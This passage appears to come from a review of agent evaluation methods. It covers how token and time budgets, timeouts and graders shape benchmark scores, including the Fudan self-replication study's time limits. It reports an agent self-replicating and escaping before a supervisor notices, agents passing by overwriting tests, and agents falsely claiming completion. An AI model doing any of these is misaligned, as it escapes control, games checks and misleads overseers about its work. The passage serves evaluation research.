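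Suppose 40 of 100 trials succeed, 10 end with a wrong answer and 50 time out. The pass rate is 40%, but with unlimited time it could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If 55 trials had ended with a wrong answer and only 5 had timed out, the range would be 40% to 45%. Reporting the number of timeouts next to the pass rate takes little effort and shows how much the time limit could have lowered the rate.

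An evaluator can learn more by plotting score against budget, and this does not require new trials for each budget. McFadyen and colleagues record the final credited score $s_i$ of run $i$ and the number of tokens $\kappa_i$ at which the run first reached it. The run's score at a smaller budget $t$ is $s_i$ if $\kappa_i \le t$ and 0 otherwise, and the average over all runs gives the curve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does the same with money by applying lower dollar limits to finished runs. The method assumes that an agent behaves the same way whatever its limit. An agent that knows it has few tokens may hurry and submit early, in which case a curve derived from long runs will understate what it can do on a small budget.

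To judge whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score there with the score at half that budget:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

$g$ is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. An agent whose score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 62% at 10 million has $g = 6.6$, so 62% is a lower bound, and the agent would probably score higher with a larger budget.

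The lower bound depends on how the grader treats later mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best submission so far, so their curves can't go down. When they instead scored the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Rates fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A longer run can lower the score in the same way if the grader checks only the final state of the environment.

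Incomplete observations also affect the human data. METR expresses an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, at which the agent succeeds with a given probability. It takes those lengths mostly from people's successful attempts. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that measured task lengths would rise if it treated a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X. It chose not to because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the choice affects the length of the horizons much more than their growth rate.

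### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent much of 2026 measuring how budgets change scores. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, reports tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, which each tested models released up to November 2025 on their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. AISI's scaffold kept these long runs going with *compaction*, which shortens the earlier part of a transcript that no longer fits into the model's context window.

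Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points but required twice as many extra tokens as the previous doubling. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI cautions that it ran too few trials to estimate the success rates precisely, though enough to show that they rise with the budget.

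McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then tested whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model had ten runs per task. In five runs, the harness reported whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other five, it only acknowledged each submission. Models could submit up to 999 times. The table compares each benchmark's usual published limit, converted to tokens, with the larger limit in the study. Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

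| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

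The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether answers were correct and 8.3 points without it. So part of the benefit of a large budget on that benchmark came from being able to keep guessing until the harness confirmed an answer.

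AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This seems to contradict the first two rows of the table, but both results can be right because they start from different budgets. Most of the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens lies within the range that public tests already cover, while the table counts only gains beyond that range. The table's starting point for Terminal-Bench is also high, because 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. A typical task under the public rules probably stops much nearer to 1 million tokens, where a larger budget would still help.

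The effect on time horizons is larger still. AISI estimates that frontier models in mid-2026, given 2.5 million tokens, succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take humans about 2 hours, and that raising the budget to 50 million tokens extends this to about 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 4-hour one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an earlier post on the same kind of tasks, puts the longest task in the suite at 12 hours and counts only six tasks that take eight hours or more. The 14-hour estimate therefore extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the longest task. There is good evidence that the horizon rises steeply with the budget, but it is hard to know from six tasks whether it rises to 10 hours or 20.

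Budgets also change how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted frontier trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months if its trend were 60% steeper. The trend is probably steeper at the larger budget because newer models make better use of long runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more often, and less consistently by using fewer tokens. A small fixed budget hides the first two improvements.

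### Why longer tasks need more tokens

A task that takes a person longer usually involves reading more files, making more attempts and checking more results. An agent has to do most of that work too, and all of it uses tokens. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. Even these minimums grew with the time the tasks take a person, which suggests that waste alone does not explain why longer tasks use more tokens.

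Token use grows roughly as a power law, $\text{tokens} \approx c\,h^{\alpha}$, where $h$ is the human time and $\alpha$ lies between 0.7 and 1.0. At $\alpha = 1$, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI's examples don't fit these exponents. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour at millions and a week at billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so the exponents imply 18 to 60 times the tokens, but the examples imply about a thousand times. The exponents are more trustworthy than the examples because they come from a fit to the data. They may still be somewhat low, because tasks that need more tokens than any agent's limit allows can't appear among the successes, and those tasks are mostly long.

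With a fixed token budget, an agent can make a full attempt at short tasks but is more likely to run out of tokens on long ones, so the effect of the budget can be mistaken for a limit on the agent's ability. For example, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The power law also gives a rough check on the horizon estimates. If tokens were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times as large would let an agent complete tasks 20 to 72 times as long. The measured horizon grew only about sevenfold, so the models still failed most of the longer tasks for other reasons.

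### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them equally among ten. A long run gives the agent room to explore and to find and fix its mistakes, while separate short runs keep a bad early decision in one from affecting the others. If $F(b)$ is the agent's chance of solving the task within $b$ tokens and $B$ is the total budget, one long run succeeds with probability $F(B)$, and at least one of ten independent short runs succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - F(B/10))^{10}$. The short runs will all fail on a task that takes at least 2 million tokens, but on a task where each has a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

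McFadyen and colleagues compared the two methods by reanalysing their runs. The first two columns of results show the share of tasks solved at the largest budget, and the last shows roughly how large the total budget must be before ten runs outperform a single run.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
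| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Short runs help most on the two benchmarks that consist of questions without tools. On the other three, the agent works in an environment that keeps its progress, and dividing the budget into separate runs loses that progress. The newest models gained least from dividing the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten runs than with one. The ten-run figures also count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, which assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. That is often possible when software tests can check the results, but not when a patient receives ten different pieces of medical advice.

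*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a baseline for judging when a long run has gone on too long. It rates an agent's solutions on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose two copies of an agent make independent attempts and each keeps its best. If one copy makes ten times as many attempts as the other, it is ten times as likely to produce the better solution, so independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

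The four agent systems in the study kept improving on all four benchmarks as the number of tokens rose from 100,000 to 100 million. The gain from each increase rose to a peak and then declined. Once the gain drops below 400 points per tenfold increase, the tokens are better used for fresh attempts, provided that someone can recognise the best one.

### When more budget doesn't help

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. Raising their budget more than 600-fold added 0.3 points. The models had no tools and nothing to check an answer against, so they could only reconsider it. AISI concludes more generally that extra compute helps most where an agent can test its own work, for example by running the code it wrote.

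McFadyen and colleagues' method may itself have flattened some of these curves. Their harness ended a run when another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. In runs without feedback, this rule ended 100% of the HealthBench runs and 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs; the other 8% ran out of tokens. An agent that submits equivalent answers three times probably won't produce a different one, but the rule prevents the fourth attempt that would test this.

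More tool calls don't guarantee a higher score either. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench, where agents attack systems, rose with spending. But on BOTS v1, a benchmark for defenders, larger budgets and more tool calls brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while costing less than some of its rivals.

### The case for tight limits

The results so far favour large budgets for finding out what an agent can do at all. Yet AISI itself uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running measurements of hacking ability. AISI acknowledges that this understates the models' ability, but says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The horizon is the task length at which success drops to 80%, so calculating it requires some failures. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and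 Claude Mythos Preview always solved all six. The limit keeps old tasks hard enough to distinguish between models and keeps new results comparable with earlier ones.

This is a reasonable stopgap, but it means the evaluation measures whether an agent can do a task within the limit, not whether it can do the task at all. The speed of the trend also depends on the limit, as AISI's later figures show. Harder tasks would solve the problem without that side effect, and AISI is developing them.

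Cost is a more lasting reason to limit runs. In the March experiment, AISI spent about $10 on an average run at the 50-million-token limit and less than $60 on any run. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. To help evaluators choose a budget, Irregular proposed the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money mostly prolongs hopeless runs.

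The limit with the lowest cost per success suits a buyer better than a safety tester. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time at $3 a run, or 58% of the time at $10 a run with a larger limit. Each success costs $6 with the smaller limit and about $17 with the larger one, so this measure favours the smaller limit. But the smaller limit misses successes on the hardest tasks, which a tester looking for dangerous abilities most needs to see. If a model keeps improving as the limit rises, the tester also has difficulty putting an upper bound on its abilities. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now improve well past the largest amount of compute they used on any task in training, which makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate.

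Efficiency is also worth measuring for its own sake, and an evaluator can measure it without choosing a single limit. A July note by METR (2026) starts from the curve $s_A(x)$, the score that agent $A$ reaches for an expenditure of $x$. A user with preferences $U$ over score and expenditure will pick the best point on the curve. The agent's ability is then the score $\hat{s}_A$ that the user would value as much as that point if it required no expenditure: $U(\hat{s}_A, 0) = \max_x U(s_A(x), x)$. The Decoder describes a related METR measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an agent and a human cost the same for an equal improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it.

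### How Terminal-Bench and METR set their limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave each task its own time limit, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. Version 4.0, from August 2026, gives every task 8 hours. To choose this limit, its developers ran the tasks with far more time and computing resources than they expected agents to need, then picked a setting that left the scores unchanged. The strongest models now rarely or never time out, so the speed of a provider's servers hardly affects their scores. Memory and processor limits can also cause failures, which should be counted with crashed runs.

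Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and sometimes still reached the limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens across all its runs, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. An 8-hour limit does little to penalise that difference, so readers who care about efficiency have to check token use or cost alongside the score. The developers also treat any change to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun every trial, so scores from earlier versions are not comparable with those from version 4.0.

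METR says it first adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then launches six runs of each test task under a token limit and a time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. It does not state either limit in that description. The philosopher Toby Ord, who asked METR for its cost data, explains that its headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost, so METR runs models until their performance levels off.

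METR's horizons and those AISI measures at 2.5 million tokens are therefore different quantities, even though both are in hours of human work. AISI notes that its doubling time of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's results, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because AISI's own trend is steeper at larger token budgets.

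## Giving larger models more time

Evaluators usually apply the same limits to every model they compare. For example, *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gave dozens of models the same limits of 250 steps and 2 hours per task, and counted any run that reached the time limit as a failure. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the benchmark's maintainers withdrew an apparent leader's score because the agent's developers had allowed 30 minutes on every task, although most tasks had a 5-minute limit. The maintainers compared this to giving one student extra time in an exam. When the developers reran the agent under the correct limits, it regained first place.

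The Fudan self-replication study instead gave models with more than 30 billion parameters 2 hours and smaller models 40 minutes. By the exam comparison, the smaller models took a harder test. Extra time can still be fair if it makes up for a delay unrelated to ability, so whether this rule was fair depends on the reasons for it.

### Two reasons that conflict

Pan and colleagues justify their time limits mainly by how long an agent needs to transfer its model files. They also compare the limits with how long a human supervisor would take to notice that the AI is escaping.

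Larger files take longer to transfer, which supports giving larger models a longer limit. But a supervisor has no reason to take three times as long to notice a larger model copying itself, and a bigger transfer may be easier to spot. The supervisor comparison therefore supports a single limit for all models, with slow transfers counting against the agent as they would in a real escape. An evaluator has to choose between measuring whether an agent can copy itself at all and measuring whether it can do so before somebody intervenes.

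The paper also describes the threshold in two ways. The methods section sets it at 30 billion parameters, while the overview gives the example of 2 hours for models with "more than 70B parameters". The two are consistent, but a reader of the overview alone couldn't tell which limit applied to the five models between 32 and 42 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tied for the highest success rate.

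### How much time the transfer needs

A rough calculation shows how much of the extra time could come from the transfer. It assumes that each parameter takes up 2 bytes, which is common, and that files move at 100 MB per second.

| | 14 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 28 GB | 140 GB |
| Transfer time | 5 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Time limit | 40 minutes | 120 minutes |
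| Time left for everything else | 35 minutes | 97 minutes |

The larger model has almost three times as long for the rest of the task. A limit that made up only for its longer transfer would be about 59 minutes instead of 120. If files moved at about 23 MB per second, the transfers would take 20 and 100 minutes, leaving each agent 20 minutes for the rest of the task.

The real transfers were probably faster than that, because both containers ran on one physical server and the files didn't have to cross the internet. The files were probably smaller too, because the copy had to run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which can't hold a 140 GB model. A file name in one of the paper's examples contains "gptq", the name of a compression method that often stores a parameter in about half a byte. At that size, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB and transfers in 6 minutes,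 only slightly longer than the uncompressed smaller model takes.

Larger models also tend to generate text more slowly on the same hardware. A conventional model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with five times as many parameters can take up to about five times as long per token. Slower generation would justify extra time throughout the run, but the total number of parameters is a poor guide to how much. Phi-3.5-MoE has 41.9 billion parameters, but as a *mixture-of-experts* model it uses only some of them for each token. All of them still have to be transferred, although the model generates text at the speed of a smaller one.

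Measured differences in speed between larger and smaller models can be small. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, timed agents built on three mixture-of-experts models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. All three took between 6.0 and 7.2 steps per minute. The smallest generated text faster but divided its work into more, shorter steps. Running code and other tools took up more than half of each model's time, and a larger model doesn't make those tools slower.

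### Success rose with size, and so did the time allowed

According to Pan and colleagues, success rates rose from 10% to 70% as model size increased from 14 to 123 billion parameters. The time limit tripled over the same range, so the effects of size and time are confounded. Because of the threshold, models of similar size also had very different time limits. Gemma-2-27B, with 27.2 billion parameters, had 40 minutes, while Qwen2.5-32B, with 32.8 billion, had 2 hours.

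Comparisons between models with the same time limit avoid this problem. The two best systems, which tied despite their difference in size, both had 2 hours. Pan and colleagues also counted the milestones each system reached, such as gaining access to the second container and transferring the files. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32% higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which had the same limit, and 371% higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which had a third of the time. Only the 32% difference is unaffected by unequal time limits, and it compares two versions of a model of the same size.

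Still, time probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30% of its trials within 40 minutes. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B took 32 steps in one successful run. With the 35 minutes calculated above, a small model could spend about 66 seconds on each of 32 steps, which is enough for most commands, though installing software or loading a model can take longer.

The paper doesn't report what share of small-model trials timed out or when the large models' successes came, and both figures would help settle the question. A longer limit could have raised the small models' success rates by at most the share of their trials that timed out. If nearly all of the large models' successes came within 40 minutes, the extra time hardly mattered.

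The researchers may be able to work out both from their logs, but only new trials could show how the small models would do with 2 hours.

*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (Transluce, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, in Transluce's runs. The newer model also timed out in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. On tasks where neither timed out, the newer model was 7 points ahead. This suggests that it fell behind because of the time limit, not a loss of ability. It doesn't prove that the newer model is better, because leaving out the timeouts favours tasks that both models finish quickly.

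### Varying size and time separately

Wiedmann and colleagues avoided the confounding by testing each of the three model sizes with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Their agents had to find and operate a specialist scientific model, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. The score is 0 if the agent does no better than its language model alone, and 1 if it matches the specialist model.

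With more time, agents of every size submitted answers more often, but the quality of those answers changed less. Between the 5-minute and 20-minute limits, the average score fell by 0.067 for the smallest model and 0.030 for the middle one, and rose by 0.025 for the largest. Runs without an answer received no score, so part of the decline came from weak runs that timed out under shorter limits but counted toward the average under longer ones. When the researchers compared only settings with at least three submitted answers at every limit, the smallest model's decline disappeared. An evaluator who counted missing answers as failures might well find that all three sizes gained from extra time.

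*InferenceBench* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 between 1 and 8 hours to make a language model run faster. Extra time helped the stronger models at first, but the gains soon levelled off and then reversed slightly, partly because longer runs more often ended in a failed or invalid result.

Both studies suggest that stronger models make better use of extra time. If that also holds for self-replication, the gap between large and small models in the Fudan study would have been about the same if every model had been given 2 hours, and narrower if every model had been given 40 minutes.

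The effect of time can also vary between models of similar ability. Time was one of the weaker influences on the Qwen models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, but the strongest on Claude Sonnet 5, which they consider roughly comparable to the largest Qwen. Sonnet 5 took fewer steps per minute than the Qwen models, so faster generation doesn't explain why it gained more from extra time.

### Alternatives to a size threshold

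A rule based on parameter counts can't cover most of the leading models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the sizes of their models. Guesses from product names are unreliable, and even a correct guess may not predict how long a run takes. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that analyse compiled programs, describes its fastest agents as the largest. The median run with Claude Opus 4.5 lasted 1.9 minutes. Run times depended mostly on how soon an agent solved the problem or gave up.

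The simplest alternative is to give every model the longest limit that any of them needs, and record when each success occurs. In the Fudan study, this would have required up to 80 more minutes for each of the 200 small-model trials, or at most 267 hours of server time. That is a long time for one server, but readers could then compare the models at any shorter limit.

The recording is easy to automate. *AgentTime* (2026) removes its benchmarks' own time limits and times each run with an outside process that the agent can't see or change. There is also some evidence that long runs can show how agents would score under shorter limits. On two tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, runs with half the time limit scored about the same as full-length runs had at their halfway point. However, the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

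An evaluator who wants to compensate for delays can measure them. For model $m$, the limit would be

$$L_m = d_m + n\,t_m,$$

where $d_m$ is the time to transfer and load the model's files, $t_m$ is its average time per step and $n$ is the same number of steps for every model. If a small model needs 5 minutes for the transfer and 15 seconds per step, 100 steps give it a limit of 30 minutes. A large model that needs 23 minutes and 30 seconds per step would have 73 minutes. One measured transfer time per model would suit the Fudan task well, because the agents moved the whole folder with a single command in about 90% of cases.

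*Timely Machine* (2026) uses a rule like the second term for its games and machine-learning tasks, multiplying a measured time per step by a fixed constant. A slower model therefore gets more time but roughly the same number of steps. On its other tasks, the limit is a multiple of the time the same model took without one. This is useful for studying how a model responds to time pressure but poor for comparing models, because a model that wastes half its time in the untimed run gets twice the limit it otherwise would. Time measurements also apply only to the hardware used. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) warns against comparing its own timings across two kinds of AI chip.

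### Stopping the clock while the model computes

A simulator allows a different solution. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *γ-Scape*, tested four robot-control systems on 220 simulated household tasks, and the simulated world stood still whenever a model was computing. The basic time budget depends on the task and not on the model:

$$B = 2(9.6L + 65M) + 300 + 300\max(A, 1),$$

where $B$ is in seconds, $L$ is the length of the required route in metres, $M$ is the number of handling operations and $A$ is the number of objects to pick up. Carrying one object 8 metres and putting it down involves two handling operations, so the robot has about 17 minutes. A slow model loses none of that time.

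The four systems still didn't have equal limits. Two had their budgets converted into robot actions at 30 per second, and one of these was also limited to ten rounds of program revision. A third used the limits stored with each task. The fourth, OWMM-Agent, had at most 20 model turns. It runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, while the other three use GPT-6 Astra. OWMM-Agent completed 4.1% of the tasks, compared with 21.8% for the best system, RAX. Model size alone can't explain this difference, because OWMM-Agent also had its own turn limit and no explicit actions for opening doors or using two hands. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the results as comparisons of whole systems, including their tools and budgets.

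These percentages also depend on how the researchers selected trials. They ran each system on each task until they had three valid trials, replacing any that an infrastructure failure had spoiled, and kept the best one. A task therefore counts as completed if at least one of the three trials succeeded, so RAX's average success rate per trial could be anywhere from 7.3% to 21.8%, and OWMM-Agent's from 1.4% to 4.1%.

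Outside a simulator, stopping the clock during model calls can create a new imbalance. At the shorter limits in *OWE-Bench*, the median run spent 93% to 99% of its time in model calls with GPT models and 32% to 73% with Claude models. If only the remaining time counted, a typical GPT run could last at least 14 times as long as the stated limit, and a typical Claude run less than 4 times. Background programs would also keep running while the clock was stopped, so an agent in the Fudan task could start copying its files and use none of its time allowance while its model worked out the next step.

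When a task depends on real time, a slow model should lose time. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents, includes tasks that require an action at the right moment. Its simulated clock stops during each model call, then moves forward by the time the model took to generate its output. This lets evaluators separate server failures from slow generation, which counts against the agent. When the researchers removed the effect of generation time, scores rose, especially for models that reason at length before acting.

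The same approach would suit the Fudan study if its time limit represents a supervisor's reaction time. Every model would have the same number of minutes, and both the transfer and the model's own computing would count toward them.

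## Deciding when a run counts as a success

The success criterion is the rule for deciding whether a trial succeeded. For the flight-booking agent, a precise criterion might be that the database holds exactly one new reservation, with the right passenger, date and route. Such rules are harder to write than they look, and audits of well-known benchmarks have found faults that changed scores by tens of percentage points.

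### Two conditions for a valid test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that must both hold for a score to measure the ability under test. *Task validity* means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has that ability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader records a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

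τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, breaks the first condition. Some of its customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without knowing any airline rules. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks. A do-nothing agent therefore scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

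In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics processors. The grader runs each program on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout, so a program that fails on other arrays can still pass.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. The researchers then measured the effect of some of the faults:

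| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the requests an agent should refuse | 38% for a do-nothing agent |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the arrays | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, and the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed | 28 points too low for one agent |

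In SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests. The researchers picked the ten benchmarks for their popularity and range, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. It also doesn't measure how many tasks each fault affects, which the table shows can vary from a few to more than a third.

### Five kinds of check

Most graders use one or more of five kinds of check, and each has its own typical errors.

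| Check | What the grader examines | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Files or database after the trial | A skipped step left no trace | The agent reached a different, equally good state |
| Software tests | The behaviour of the agent's code on chosen inputs | The tests miss a case the code gets wrong | The tests require a detail missing from the instruction |
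| Live response | Whether a running system answers a request | Something else caused the response | The system is still starting up |
| Model as judge | The answer or the transcript | A confident wrong answer | A correct answer in unexpected words |
| Person | Any of these | An overlooked bug | The reviewer's own preferences |

The end state is usually the best evidence where it is available, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore instructs the programs that write its graders to use the database as evidence, rather than the conversation, whenever both bear on a requirement. But the database doesn't show whether every requirement was met. If an agent has to ask the customer for confirmation before issuing a refund, only the transcript can show whether it asked.

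Checks of the end state also differ in how many wrong attempts they catch. Zhang and colleagues tested the grader of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with attempts they knew to be right or wrong. The wrong ones included near-misses, made by removing one step from a correct solution or changing one value slightly. On 89 of 146 tasks, the grader judged every attempt correctly. On 33, it passed at least one near-miss and caught 53% of them on average. On the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, the same fault that Zhu and colleagues had found in τ-bench.

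Software tests are fast and repeatable, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of. DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, has hand-written tests meant to accept any working solution, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest official graders they examined. But on 36 of 106 tasks, the researchers could delete a whole block of changes from the reference solution and still get full marks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a much more favourable result from the company Datacurve, which found that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions only 0.3% of the time.

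Both results can be right. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made incomplete solutions and counted a task if any of them passed. Datacurve looked at what ten model configurations submitted, and agents may seldom leave out exactly the part that the tests miss. A grader's false-pass rate therefore depends partly on the attempts it grades, and it may rise when a different agent makes different mistakes.

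A live response, such as the copied agent's answer to the tester's greeting in the Fudan study, shows that something works at that moment, but not who made it work. In CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, one attack is to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether that server had received a request, so the agent could pass by contacting the server itself. When Zhu and colleagues prevented this, success rates fell by 10%.

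A language model can judge answers that no fixed test could cover, but its verdicts may not be consistent. MCP-Atlas uses one model judge for all its tasks, and its instructions allow numbers to be 5% off. Zhang and colleagues gave this judge the same input twice for each of 500 tasks, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable, and the verdict changed on 72 tasks. The judge also rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40 tasks. It rejected correct paraphrases on 47 tasks. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each aspect of quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

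People are the usual standard for checking other graders, but they also disagree with one another. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They reviewed the patches without knowing which were human-written, and accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

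That half is not the tests' false-pass rate, because some patches were rejected for code style and the agents had no chance to revise their work. Other patches were rejected because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else, and passing those was a grading error under any reasonable criterion. The study's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportions may have changed since.

### Success that comes and goes

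An evaluation can count a run as a success if the goal condition holds at any step, or only if it holds at the last step. Let $g_t = 1$ if the condition holds at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the last step. The first criterion is then $\max_t g_t = 1$, and the second is $g_T = 1$. If the goal is to put an eggplant in the sink, a robot that does so but then knocks it out again before the run ends meets only the first criterion.

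Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, counts a run as a success if the robot meets the success condition at any step. The example code in its *Evaluation* guide checks the condition at every step, up to 500 times, and ends the trial at the first success, so a robot that would have undone its work moments later still passes. AutoEval grades only the final image. Checking at every step suits a task such as pressing a button, where the effect is complete as soon as it happens. If the user needs the object to stay put, the criterion should require the condition to hold at the end of the run or for several seconds.

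Checking at every step also gives the grader more chances to make an error. A simulator can supply the object's exact position, but a classifier working from camera images will sometimes be wrong. If it wrongly reports success in 0.1% of images, and its errors are independent, a failed trial with 500 checks has a 39% chance of passing. Errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 0.1%.

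An agent may also reach the goal without recognising it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which act in a simulated physical world and have to report when they have finished. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. Gemini-3.1-Pro had only 4 such failures. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that, as a result, systems that reach the goal about equally often can differ by up to 19.7 points in measured success.

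Whether a trial should pass if the agent completes the task but then times out depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A user who has to wait for the agent to stop gets little benefit from a result it never reports, but a safety tester who wants to know whether an agent can do something dangerous should count the trial as a success. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 grades timed-out trials on the state the agent left, rather than failing them automatically, and that 11.8% of them pass.

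### Claims of success

An agent's statement that it has finished a task is poor evidence that it has. *RUIBench* (2026) gave coding agents control of robots and found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes, and 70.9% of Codex's, ended with a claim of completion. A check that used only the last camera frames the agent had already received identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents often had evidence that they had failed.

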